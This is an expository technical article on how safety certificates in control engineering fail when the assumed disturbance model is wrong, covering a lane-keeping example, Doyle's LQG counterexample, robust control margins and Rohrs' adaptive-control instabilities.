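# Safety certificates when the assumed disturbance model is wrong

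## What a safety certificate assumes about disturbances

A safety certificate is a proof, or a computed bound, that a system will stay safe as long as stated assumptions hold. The idea comes from control engineering, where it is used for machines such as aircraft, cars and robots, and researchers have since extended it to image classifiers and language models. Nearly every certificate relies on an assumption about which disturbances can occur, called the disturbance model. A disturbance is anything that affects the system and that its controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or an unexpected load. The disturbance model comes from measurement, experience or mathematical convenience, and the proof cannot establish that it is correct.

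Engineers divide a controlled system into the plant, which is the thing under control (such as a drone), and the controller, which is the device or program that chooses the plant's inputs. Under feedback, the controller measures the plant's state and uses it to choose the next input. The state is the set of numbers that describe the plant's present condition, such as height and speed. The system is safe if the state never leaves a region that the designer has marked as acceptable.

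Checking this directly would mean following every possible path of the state forever. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to find a smaller region inside the acceptable one and show that, at every point on its edge, the controller has some action that keeps the state from moving outward. Such a region is called an invariant set because a state that starts inside stays inside. The tutorial covers systems without disturbances. With disturbances, the same condition must hold for every disturbance in an assumed collection, called the disturbance set and often written W.

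*Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this condition as an implication: if the disturbance lies in W and the present state lies in the set B, then the next state lies in B. Applying this at every step gives the full certificate that the system stays safe if every disturbance lies in W. If a disturbance falls outside W, the premise is false and the implication holds whatever happens next, so the event does not refute the certificate. The system may well stay safe, but the certificate gives no information about whether it will.

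Reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science, shows most clearly how little such a statement requires once its premise fails. In this field, an algorithm builds a program from a specification of the form "assumption implies guarantee". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the specification permits the system to stop serving all planes. Worse, a system can satisfy the specification by making the assumption false. They compare this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and then injures one. To prevent this, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the system have no way to falsify its own assumption. Bloem and colleagues also ask that a small violation cause only a small loss.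 This property is called graceful degradation, and whether a system has it depends on facts that the implication leaves out.

### A system in one line

Take a vehicle that tries to keep to the middle of a lane. Let x(k) be its distance from the middle at step k, with the edges of the lane at 1 and −1, and let w(k) be a sideways push from the wind. The rule of motion is

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k).

The factor 0.9 combines the effects of the plant and the controller. For example, the vehicle alone might drift outward from x to 1.2x in a step, and the steering might correct by 0.3x, leaving 0.9x.

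Assume that |w| is at most 0.1. If |x| is at most 1, the next position is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 from the middle. The range |x| ≤ 1 is therefore invariant and the vehicle never leaves its lane, which completes the certificate. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) gives the general formula. When each step shrinks the state by a factor λ and the disturbance adds at most ν, the range |x| ≤ ν/(1 − λ) is invariant. Here, ν/(1 − λ) = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

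Suppose now that the wind can push with 0.12. The formula then gives a range of 1.2. The guaranteed range grows by a fifth, in proportion to the error in the assumption, which is an example of graceful degradation. A steady push of 0.12 takes 18 steps to move the vehicle from the middle of the lane over the edge, and never moves it beyond 1.2, so nobody gets hurt if there is a hard shoulder.

Suppose instead that w = 0.15x, so the push grows with the distance from the middle. The rule becomes x(k+1) = 1.05x(k), and the distance grows by 5% a step without limit. But |w| stays within 0.1 as long as |x| is below 0.67. If a vehicle starts at 0.1, its first 39 pushes are all within the bound, and an engineer who checked them against the disturbance model would find no violation. Nine steps after the first violation, the vehicle is out of its lane.

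The difference arises because the push always points outward and grows with x, not because of its size. At the edge of the lane the push is 0.15, and a wind that could blow with 0.15 in any direction, independently of the vehicle, would only widen the range to 1.5. To combine the two cases, let w = cx + v, where v is ordinary wind of at most 0.1. The invariant range is then 0.1/(0.1 − c), which is 1.25 for c = 0.02, 2 for c = 0.05 and 10 for c = 0.09. At c = 0.1, no bounded range is invariant.

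A margin is how far reality can differ from the model before a guaranteed property is lost. If the property is that the vehicle stays within *some* bounded range, this system has an unlimited margin against stronger wind but a margin of only 0.1 against wind that depends on position.

### Sets, laws and sets of laws

The bound |w| ≤ 0.1 is a bounded-set disturbance model, which assumes that values inside the set can occur in any order and values outside it never occur. An engineer may prefer a probability model, such as independent pushes drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. These pushes exceed the bound on almost a third of all steps, so the certificate above does not apply. But they mostly cancel out, and in the long run the vehicle is outside its lane on only about one step in 76,000.

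The guarantee is weaker when the noise has no upper limit. Fochesato and colleagues point out that the state then eventually leaves the safe set with probability one, so they certify a probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps.

The law may also be uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the third option, which is to assume a set of possible laws (an "ambiguity set") and design for the worst one. In the lane example, suppose we know only that the pushes are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every law with a given spread, then guarantees that the vehicle is outside its lane at most about 5% of the time. This bound is some 4,000 times the figure for the bell curve, so the lower figure depends heavily on the bell curve being the right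 shape.

### Four ways to be wrong

A disturbance can be larger than the model allows, enter by another route, depend on the system's own state or actions, or change over time.

Of these, excess size is the mildest in the lane, and a large push need not do any harm. A single push of 0.5, five times the bound, moves a vehicle from the middle to 0.5, and the steering then brings it back. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) builds on this observation. For each state, its margin is the least total effort that a disturbance would need to cause a failure. Its safety filter, a component that overrides another controller's unsafe actions, then guards against every disturbance whose total effort stays within a budget. In a simulation with brief, strong peaks, filters that assumed a bound at each moment allowed collisions when the peaks exceeded it, while the filter with a budget stayed safe in the runs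 shown. A budget is still an assumption, and a constant breeze of 0.01 eventually exceeds any budget, although it never moves the vehicle further than 0.1.

Every statement about w may remain true when a disturbance enters by another route. If the sensor misreads the position by e, the steering corrects by 0.3(x + e), so a misreading of 0.1 can add 0.03 to each step. The range then grows to 1.3 even though the wind stays within its bound. Proofs often specify the route. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which applies control theory to the output of a language model, assumes that disturbances act only through the channel by which the controller itself intervenes. Its guarantee therefore covers errors in the intervention but not disturbances that reach the model in some other way, however small.

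A disturbance can depend on the system's own state, as in the case w = 0.15x. Worn steering that delivers only half of each correction produces this disturbance, because the vehicle moves from x to 1.2x − 0.15x = 1.05x. The controller's own actions then determine the disturbance.

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, is a full-sized example. It swayed sideways under the crowd on its opening day in 2000. Until then, bridge designers had paid little attention to sideways forces, because a walker's sideways push is about a tenth of the vertical one and they expected the pushes of an uncoordinated crowd to have a negligible effect. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that the pushes do not cancel. When the deck moves sideways, the angles of the walkers' legs change, and on average the resulting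 force acts in the direction of the motion. Each walker therefore slightly reduces the bridge's damping, its tendency to come to rest. With N walkers the damping is c₀ + Nσ, where c₀ is the damping of the empty bridge and σ is negative on average. Once N exceeds the critical number −c₀/σ, the sway grows exponentially. The popular explanation is that the crowd fell into step, but Belykh and colleagues think that any falling into step was a consequence of the sway. Below the critical number, the sway is slight. On the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, 73 walkers produced a peak acceleration of 0.2 m/s², and 145 walkers produced 1.2 m/s².

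A proof may bound a state-dependent disturbance by first assuming that the state stays bounded, as *Cascade Extended State Observer for Active Disturbance Rejection Control Applications* (2020) explicitly does. This is circular if the proof is meant to show that the state stays bounded. In the lane, |w| ≤ 0.1 provided that |x| ≤ 0.67, but nothing keeps |x| below 0.67. For continuous-time systems, *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) shows that the disturbance bound only has to hold along the whole edge of one invariant set to keep the state inside that set. A push of 0.15x is largest at that edge, where the bound has to hold.

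A disturbance bound that was once correct can become wrong as conditions change. In the example, the steering can wear down to two thirds of its original strength before it can no longer overcome the vehicle's drift, so testing the vehicle when new does not show whether it is safe after wear. Re-estimating the bound from recent data helps but requires a new assumption. In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm has an absolute guarantee if the designer knows how fast the disturbance can vary. If the controller must estimate that rate from a sliding window of measurements, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the measurements in the window are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails while conditions are changing, because the order then does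 carry information. Wang and Axehill also note that a system with several state variables can be stable under each fixed set of conditions but unstable when the conditions switch arbitrarily.

Real disturbances can combine these errors. Fisac and colleagues flew a small quadrotor under a certificate that allowed for unmodelled vertical accelerations of up to 2 m/s², which they considered conservative. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the ground that blew sideways. The quadrotor used thrust to stay level, which disturbed its height in a way the model did not include, and the effect was stronger the lower it flew. Without a check on the model during flight, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly.

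### The price of a larger set

Assuming a larger bound as a precaution, such as 0.2 where 0.1 seems right, can leave nothing to certify. In the lane example, with edges at 1 and pushes of up to 0.12, no starting point is safe, because 18 pushes of that size in the same direction carry the vehicle out even from the exact middle. Wang and Axehill prove that, for stable linear systems, a safe set exists exactly when the smallest closed invariant set that the disturbances permit fits inside the limits. In the lane, that set extends to 1.2, past the edges, so raising the bound from 0.1 to 0.12 reduces the certified range from the whole lane to nothing.

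A better controller reduces this effect. Suppose the steering can correct by at most 0.3 a step, but the designer may use all of it at any position. From the edge of a range r, the vehicle drifts to 1.2r, full steering subtracts 0.3, and the worst push adds the assumed bound W. The result must not exceed r, so r can be at most (0.3 − W)/0.2.

| Assumed bound on the push | Certified range, steering by 0.3x | Certified range, best use of the steering |
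|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | none | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | none | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | none | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.25 |
| above 0.25 | none | none |

In the row for 0.15, the disturbance set is wide enough to cover half-strength steering, which falls short by at most 0.15. The system that diverged before therefore has a certificate again, but the designer gives up a quarter of the lane. Past 0.25, one push from the middle takes the vehicle further out than the steering can hold it.

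Fisac and colleagues describe the same dilemma for robots: a cautious bound may leave "a small or even empty safe set", and a tight one may void the guarantee. In simulations by So and colleagues, larger assumed bounds improved safety but also made the filter intervene more. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) rejects a large constant bound, the "trivial solution", because the resulting system would be "highly conservative". Guarding against a set of disturbance laws also worsens performance. In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) compare a robust controller with one designed using the true law, for a standard problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The robust controller's extra cost grows at most linearly with the size of the set while the set is small, and at most quadratically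 after that.

A designer could weigh these drawbacks sensibly if the true bound were known. Most work on robust safety assumes that it is, but *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that known bounds are uncommon in practice.

### Noise and adversaries

A certificate for a bounded set W covers the worst disturbance in W, and therefore every milder one, so it holds whether the disturbance is noise or chosen by an opponent. Fisac and colleagues compute their certificate as a game in which the disturbance is chosen to drive the system out of its safe region. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) even lets the disturbance depend on the controller's action at each step.

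Random noise and an adversary have very different effects when disturbances can fall outside W. The bell-curve noise exceeded its bound on a third of all steps but put the vehicle outside its lane on only one step in 76,000. An adversary whose pushes never exceed 0.12 can force the vehicle out of its lane in 18 steps and then keep it out permanently. The adversary looks for a disturbance that W leaves out, while noise exceeds the bound by chance and in no particular direction. If something prevents pushes above 0.1, the adversary can instead tamper with the sensor, which the certificate's assumptions don't cover because nobody thought of it.

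Past data are also much less useful for predicting attacks than for predicting noise. A long log of noise is evidence about future noise as long as conditions stay the same, but the attacks in a log were aimed at an earlier defence, and attackers will try something else once those attacks stop working.

Testing against an artificial adversary is much harsher than testing against random noise. Oh and colleagues trained an adversary to make a simulated four-legged robot fail. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time with no filter, 38% with a filter that switches to a fallback controller at the last moment, and 100% with their own design. That last result applies only to the one adversary their training found, acting within the bounds and through the inputs they gave it.

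## Doyle's 1978 example of an optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

The steering in the lane example corrected by 0.3x, a convenient number that may not be a good one. Since the 1960s, engineers have been able to calculate the best correction with linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. "Linear" describes the plant, whose motion depends only on multiples of the state and the input. "Quadratic" describes the quantity to minimise, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs, averaged over time. "Gaussian" describes the disturbance model, in which bell-curve noise of known intensity pushes the plant and corrupts the sensor readings. Athans (1984) dates the method to 1961 in *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124*, a history of the research he led at MIT.

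An LQG controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state from the sensor readings, with a feedback law, which multiplies that estimate by fixed gains to produce the input. The filter runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and continually corrects the model's state by a fixed multiple of the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings. According to the separation principle, the designer can calculate the filter as if there were no feedback law, and the feedback law as if the sensors measured the whole state perfectly, and the combination is still optimal.

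The design therefore comes with a proof that, if the plant matches the model and the noise is Gaussian, the loop is stable, meaning that deviations die away, and no other controller has a lower average cost. Stability is weaker than staying inside a lane, but safety depends on it because noise eventually drives an unstable linear system out of any bounded region.

### What full measurement guarantees

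Engineers had long measured how close a loop was to instability by its gain and phase margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise or fall before it becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, where 360° is one full cycle of a sine wave. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote American military specifications that required these margins in flight control systems to allow for modelling errors, wear and faulty calibration.

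If the sensors measure the whole state, no filter is necessary and the optimal controller is called a linear-quadratic regulator. It has large margins whatever the plant, for a reason that Rudolf Kalman found in the 1960s. Cut the loop at the plant's input, send in a sine wave of frequency ω, and let the complex number g(jω) record the size and phase with which it returns. By convention, g = −1 means that the wave returns exactly as it left and so sustains itself. Kalman proved that the optimal regulator satisfies

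|1 + g(jω)| ≥ 1

at every frequency, so the curve of g never comes within a distance of 1 of the dangerous point.

Suppose the actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands, delivers m times the commanded amount. The wave then sustains itself when m·g = −1, so the dangerous point moves to −1/m. This point lies inside the disc that the curve cannot enter whenever m is above 1/2. An extra lag of φ moves the dangerous point by a distance of 2 sin(φ/2), which is less than the disc's radius of 1 for every angle below 60°. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain falls by almost half (6 decibels) or rises by any amount, or if the phase shifts by less than 60°.

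With several inputs, the guarantee also requires a cost that weighs each input separately. Lehtomaki and colleagues break this condition to construct a regulator with almost no margin. *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) extends similar margins to nonlinear plants, again assuming that the sensors measure every state variable. Designers still rely on the guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses it to establish the same margins at an aircraft's control inputs at every design point. That controller also estimates disturbances from measurements, and the gain in the yaw-rate measurement can rise only by a factor of about 40.

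Lehtomaki and colleagues show that when a Kalman filter is added, the regulator's guaranteed margins hold at points inside the controller, where they are not needed. At the plant's input, they hold only if the filter's internal model changes whenever the real plant does. There were good reasons to expect the guarantee to survive. The filter is the mathematical dual of the regulator and has the same margins in its own internal loop, and under the separation principle the two can be designed separately and still be optimal together.

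### A plant with two states

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with an example. The abstract of his note reads, in full, "There are none." His plant has two state variables and one sensor:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The prime marks a rate of change. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The process noise w has intensity σ and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The controller's command is u, and the design assumes an actuator gain of m = 1. The optimal controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how much deviations matter compared with control effort.

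The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, and the filter corrects both estimates by d times the residual, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The closed loop has four state variables, two real and two estimated. Its deviations grow or decay at rates given by the roots of

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df].

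They can all die away only if every coefficient is positive. The gain m appears in just the last two, which gives two conditions:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

If q = σ = 60, both square roots are 8, so d = f = 10. The conditions become 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0 and 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. Positive coefficients are necessary but not sufficient for stability, and the full test raises the lower limit to 0.93 and leaves the upper limit unchanged. An actuator just over 1% stronger than specified therefore makes the optimal loop unstable. If the sensors measured both states, the same feedback law would keep the loop stable for any m above 0.2.

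The instability would be hard to notice at first. At exactly m = 1.01, and without noise, the loop can come to rest at any distance from its target. For example, it can rest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 with a command of 0.99, which the actuator turns into 1, enough to cancel the drift. The filter then estimates x₁ as 0.99, leaving a residual of 0.01, which the sensor noise would easily hide. At m = 1.02 the deviation doubles about every 16 units of time, compared with less than one unit for the uncontrolled plant.

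Larger weights make the margins even smaller. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through a discrete-time version with both weights set to 1,000. That loop tolerates gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase shift of 0.07°.

The lack of margin in Doyle's example comes from the LQG controller rather than the plant. An ordinary PID controller, which responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, can stabilise the same plant for every m above one third. It does worse than the LQG controller on the LQG cost, but that cost does not account for errors in m.

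### Why more noise did not help

When the actuator gain is wrong, the plant receives the command u plus an unexpected (m − 1)u. This extra input is a disturbance that depends on the controller's action, like the worn steering in the lane, whereas Gaussian noise is independent of what the controller does. In a stable linear loop, more noise spreads the states more widely but can't cause instability, because the noise does not appear in the polynomial above. The optimisation compares controllers only at m = 1, so it does not penalise a design that a 1% change in gain would make unstable.

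In the lane-keeping example, a larger disturbance set did protect against worn steering, because it included pushes that depend on the vehicle's position. A probability model that treats pushes as independent excludes that pattern, however intense the pushes are.

An engineer who distrusted the model might still assume extra noise as a precaution, and Doyle notes that control folklore recommended this. In his example, assuming more noise makes the loop less tolerant of a rise in gain, because the largest rise it tolerates is 1/(df) and d increases with the assumed noise σ. The middle column of the table gives this limit for q = 60. The right-hand column gives the limit for a filter that assumes noise only in the equation for x₂, where the actuator acts.

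| Assumed noise intensity σ | Tolerated rise in gain, noise on both states | Tolerated rise in gain, noise at the actuator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 214% |

Where the assumed noise enters matters more than its size. A gain error disturbs only x₂, but the noise in Doyle's model disturbs x₁ and x₂ equally. The filter therefore responds to each residual by correcting both estimates by the same amount, which is the wrong response to a gain error. A larger σ strengthens this wrong response. Noise at the actuator enters exactly where a gain error does, so assuming more of it makes the estimate rely less on the command having had its expected effect.

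At the end of his note, Doyle suggested such fictitious noise as a possible repair. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe the resulting procedure, which recovers the full-state margins at the plant's input as the assumed noise goes to infinity. It works only for minimum-phase plants, roughly those that do not first respond in the wrong direction. They also warn that very large gains make the loop react at frequencies where the model's phase is completely uncertain and a 60° margin is not enough. The designer adjusts the noise intensity to get acceptable margins, so it no longer describes any real disturbance.

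### A submarine and a fighter aircraft

Problems with LQG designs had already appeared by 1975. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount two cases and attribute both to neglected stability margins. In one, a classified study of an LQG controller for the Trident submarine, the submarine unexpectedly surfaced in simulations with moderately rough seas.

Lehtomaki and colleagues report that in a study of Trident's automatic depth control, one of the two actuators saturated, meaning that it reached its limit, and the loop became unstable. A saturated actuator that delivers a third of the command behaves like one with m = 1/3, which is below the limit of 1/2, so even the full-state guarantee would not have covered it. Rough seas presumably required large commands, in which case a disturbance of the expected kind caused a gain error simply by being large.

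The other case was the F-8C, a fighter that NASA used to test digital flight control. Athans, Greene and colleagues could not use sensors for airspeed, altitude or angle of attack, so their controller had to estimate the flight condition. They ran several LQG controllers in parallel, each designed for one flight condition and for the winds inside cumulus clouds, and blended their commands according to how well each controller's filter predicted the measurements. They acknowledged that this violated "a multitude of theoretical assumptions" and that a controller for the wrong flight condition could destabilise the aircraft. Overall performance in their simulations was nevertheless very good.

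They later became less enthusiastic. Safonov and Fan quote a 1977 paper on the project that reported "certain theoretical weaknesses" and recommended common sense in modifying designs based on pure theory. Athans recalled that the algorithm did "several strange things that we could not explain". He also recalled that Honeywell's was the only competing design eventually flight-tested successfully, and that NASA's project monitor had labelled it the most conservative.

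The F-8C example is weaker evidence about margins than Safonov and Fan suggest, because at least one of the oddities had another cause. In simulations without noise, every filter's residual shrank towards zero as the aircraft settled. The blending formula then gave the most weight to the filter with the smallest predicted residuals, regardless of the true flight condition.

### Is the problem rare in practice?

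Doyle's example is peculiar in that a single noise source pushes both states equally, and no choice of weights gives a good margin. Even as q and σ approach zero, d and f approach 4 and the tolerated rise in gain reaches only 1/16, or about 6%. LQG methods are now common in industry, often within model predictive control, which recalculates the best plan at every step. Yet one hears little about vanishing margins, perhaps because engineers who choose sensible weights don't meet the problem.

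*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that every LQG loop tolerates some mismatch between model and plant. The amount depends on the plant, so this is consistent with Doyle's result, which rules out only a guarantee that holds for all plants. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design, which is easy to do.

But sensible weights do not always give acceptable margins. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares many LQG controllers for the alignment of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, with one that engineers had tuned by hand. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin. The physicists have reason to emphasize the detector's range, but the margin got worse as the weights put more emphasis on it.

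Learning the model from data does not avoid the difficulty either. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the extra LQG cost of any controller learned from a fixed set of recorded data. The bound is high for plants like Doyle's, so learning to control them well requires a lot of data.

### Robust control and its declared sets

The general response to these failures was robust control, in which the designer specifies a set of possible errors in the plant and proves stability for all of them. Its basic tool is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames and Irwin Sandberg developed in the 1960s for nonlinear systems. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify the energy of a signal. A feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1.

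To apply the theorem to Doyle's example, write the actuator gain as 1 + Δ and treat Δ as one system and everything else as the other. For d = f = 10, the rest of the loop amplifies a sine wave of frequency ω by

100√(1 + 4ω²) / ((1 − ω²)² + 64ω²).

This is largest at ω = 0, where it equals 100, so the loop is stable for every Δ with a gain below 0.01. That includes errors that drift, lag or respond nonlinearly, as well as constant ones. Because the theorem covers this wider set, it is conservative for constant errors, certifying only gains down to 0.99 although the loop is stable at 0.93.

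H-infinity design chooses the controller to make such a peak small. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification at any frequency, while the LQG cost corresponds to an average over frequencies, in which a narrow peak counts for little. Zames brought the norm into control theory in 1981. *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021) states that, for one common description of model error, a controller stabilises every plant within a radius γ of the model exactly when a certain closed-loop norm is at most 1/γ. Designers can also combine the two criteria, as in the LIGO study, where adding an H-infinity bound to the LQG problem improved the poor margins. However, Lee and colleagues point out that some plants are fragile under any controller.

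The small-gain test can be too pessimistic when a plant has several inputs, because it allows errors that mix them in every possible way. The structured singular value, μ, considers only errors of a declared form. It is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest such error that makes the loop unstable. If errors have a size of at most 1, the loop is safe when μ is below 1 at every frequency. Doyle introduced the term in 1982, and according to Safonov and Fan he showed how to compute μ exactly for up to three separate uncertainties.

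A two-input example by Lehtomaki and colleagues shows how much depends on the declared form of the error. The second input also acts on the first state, 50 times as strongly as the first input does. If only the two gains can be wrong, either can rise without limit or fall to zero without destabilising the loop. The smallest destabilising error has size 2, and μ is 0.5. But if 8% of the first command leaks into the second actuator with its sign reversed, the loop is on the edge of instability. If the declared set includes leakage that can vary with frequency, the smallest destabilising error is about 0.07 and μ is about 14. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between them requires knowing whether commands can leak. The military specifications told engineers to vary one loop at a time, a test that this system passes easily.

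All three tools therefore leave the designer to decide what kinds of error are possible and how large they can be. Lehtomaki and colleagues observe that a model is usually accurate only for a certain range of inputs, which its makers rarely state because no law requires them to. In their view, engineers can learn the form and size of a model's errors only from experience with real applications. Adaptive controllers are designed to gather some of that information while they run, although the standard algorithms of the time could become unstable when the plant differed from their assumptions.

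## Adaptive control and the disturbances left out of its stability proofs

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs. Engineers developed adaptive control for plants that vary too much for one fixed design, such as aircraft whose control surfaces respond very differently at different speeds and altitudes. In model-reference adaptive control, a widely studied form, the designer specifies a reference model, a simple system that responds to commands as the plant should. The controller compares the plant's output with the model's and adjusts its gains until the two agree.

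Take a plant whose output y obeys y′ = −y + 2u, where u is the controller's command. Suppose it should respond like the reference model y_m′ = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the reference, the value that the operator asks for. With the control law u = k_y·y + k_r·r, the plant matches the model exactly if k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The controller starts without knowing these values. It measures the tracking error e = y − y_m and changes its gains at the rates

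k_y′ = −ye and k_r′ = −re.

If the output is positive and too high, for example, k_y falls, which reduces the command.

The stability proof is short. Let α and β be the differences between the two gains and their ideal values. The error then obeys e′ = −3e + 2(αy + βr). Now define V = ½e² + α² + β², which measures how far the whole system is from perfect tracking with ideal gains. When V is differentiated, the terms containing α and β cancel, leaving

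V′ = −3e².

V therefore never increases, so the error and the gains stay bounded, and the error converges to zero for any starting gains and any bounded reference. Unlike Doyle's optimal controller, this one adjusts to any actuator of constant strength that pushes in the right direction.

### What the general proofs assumed

By 1980, control theorists had proved similar results for plants with many state variables and a single measured output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) examined the assumptions these proofs shared in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. All the proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree. Engineers describe a linear plant by a ratio of two polynomials in s, such as 2/(s + 1) for the plant above. The relative degree is the number of roots of the denominator, called poles, minus the number of roots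 of the numerator, called zeros. For an ordinary stable plant, each unit of relative degree adds as much as 90° of lag between a fast sine wave at the input and the resulting output. The proofs also left out disturbances at the output.

Rohrs and colleagues considered both assumptions unrealistic. Every real plant has small delays and fast dynamics that its model omits, so nobody knows its true number of poles. Plants are also never completely isolated from disturbances such as the 60 Hz hum of the American mains supply.

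The relative degree matters because the proofs require a limit on phase lag. They divide the system into the adaptation law, which turns the tracking error into a correction to the command, and everything else, which turns the correction back into an error. The adaptation law is passive, meaning that on balance it never supplies energy. A loop made of a passive system and one whose lag always stays below 90° is stable, however large the gains of either part. Knowing the relative degree lets the designer keep the lag below 90°. The proof therefore relies on the plant's phase at high frequencies, where models are least accurate.

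### An operator with infinite gain

Rohrs and colleagues proved that the small-gain theorem cannot certify the loop when the lag exceeds 90°. The obstacle is the infinite gain of the adaptation law, not the lag, since the theorem ignores phase.

The law multiplies the error e by a measured signal w (the output or the reference), integrates the product to obtain a controller gain, and multiplies that gain by w again. Let e = a sin ωt and w = b + c sin ωt. The product we contains the term ac sin² ωt, whose average is ac/2. The integral therefore contains a part that grows as ½act, and the final multiplication by w turns this into a wave of the original frequency:

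½ac²t sin ωt.

The correction grows for as long as the error lasts, even though the error's amplitude is constant. *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, found an operator with this behavior in every adaptive algorithm it examined.

This growth can destabilise the system through phase or drift. Instability through phase occurs at a frequency where the rest of the loop lags by 180°. A signal at that frequency returns with its sign reversed, so the correction increasingly enlarges the error it should cancel. Instability through drift can occur at any frequency, including zero. A persistent error makes the controller's gains grow without limit, and most real plants become unstable once the feedback gain is large enough.

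### The simulations and their correction

Because these arguments were partly heuristic, Rohrs and colleagues checked them by simulation. They multiplied the plant from the example by an extra factor, which gave

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

An engineer could easily leave out the second factor, because at 1 radian per second it weakens a sine wave by less than half a percent and delays it by less than 8°. At high frequencies, however, its lag approaches 180°. A controller with gains fixed at their starting values, k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, would be stable. Instability would begin only if k_y fell to about −17.

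The adaptive system became unstable when the reference was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. The lag at 16.1 radians per second is 180°. The output and the gains grew steadily at first, then all the signals grew very quickly, even though the gains were still well within the range that would be stable if they were fixed. The system remained stable in the simulation when the reference was 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t, which has a slightly larger sine wave but a lag of only 133° at that wave's frequency.

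A designer can keep dangerous frequencies out of the reference but not out of the disturbances. The 1982 paper reported that the system became unstable with a sinusoidal output disturbance of 5.59 millionths at 16.1 radians per second, or with a constant disturbance of 3 millionths. Both figures were wrong because of errors in the simulations, which Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic pointed out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) used disturbances of 0.5 and 3.0 instead in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

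The drift itself was real, and a short calculation shows how long it takes. Set the reference to zero, add a constant disturbance d to the output, and write κ for −k_y, the strength of the feedback. The plant doubles a constant input, so the measured output is d/(1 + 2κ). The reference model's output is zero, which makes this the tracking error as well, and the adaptation law becomes

κ′ = d²/(1 + 2κ)².

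The right-hand side is always positive, so κ can only rise. κ reaches 17, where the loop becomes unstable, after about 7,200/d² seconds. With a disturbance of 3, this takes about 13 minutes. With a disturbance of 0.1, it takes more than eight days, which is longer than many tests, and with a disturbance of 3 millionths it would take 25 million years.

With d = 3, the measured error falls from 1.3 to 0.09 as κ rises from 0.65 to 17, so the controller appears to improve until it fails. Rohrs and colleagues likewise saw the output settle for a long time before the system became unstable.

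Unlike the lane-keeping vehicle, which degraded gracefully in stronger wind, this system becomes unstable under even a tiny constant disturbance if it lasts long enough. The disturbance's size affects when the system fails but not how badly. Damping also affects the timing. When Rohrs and colleagues made the plant's fast dynamics less damped, a disturbance of 0.1 took about as long to cause instability as one of 0.5 had before.

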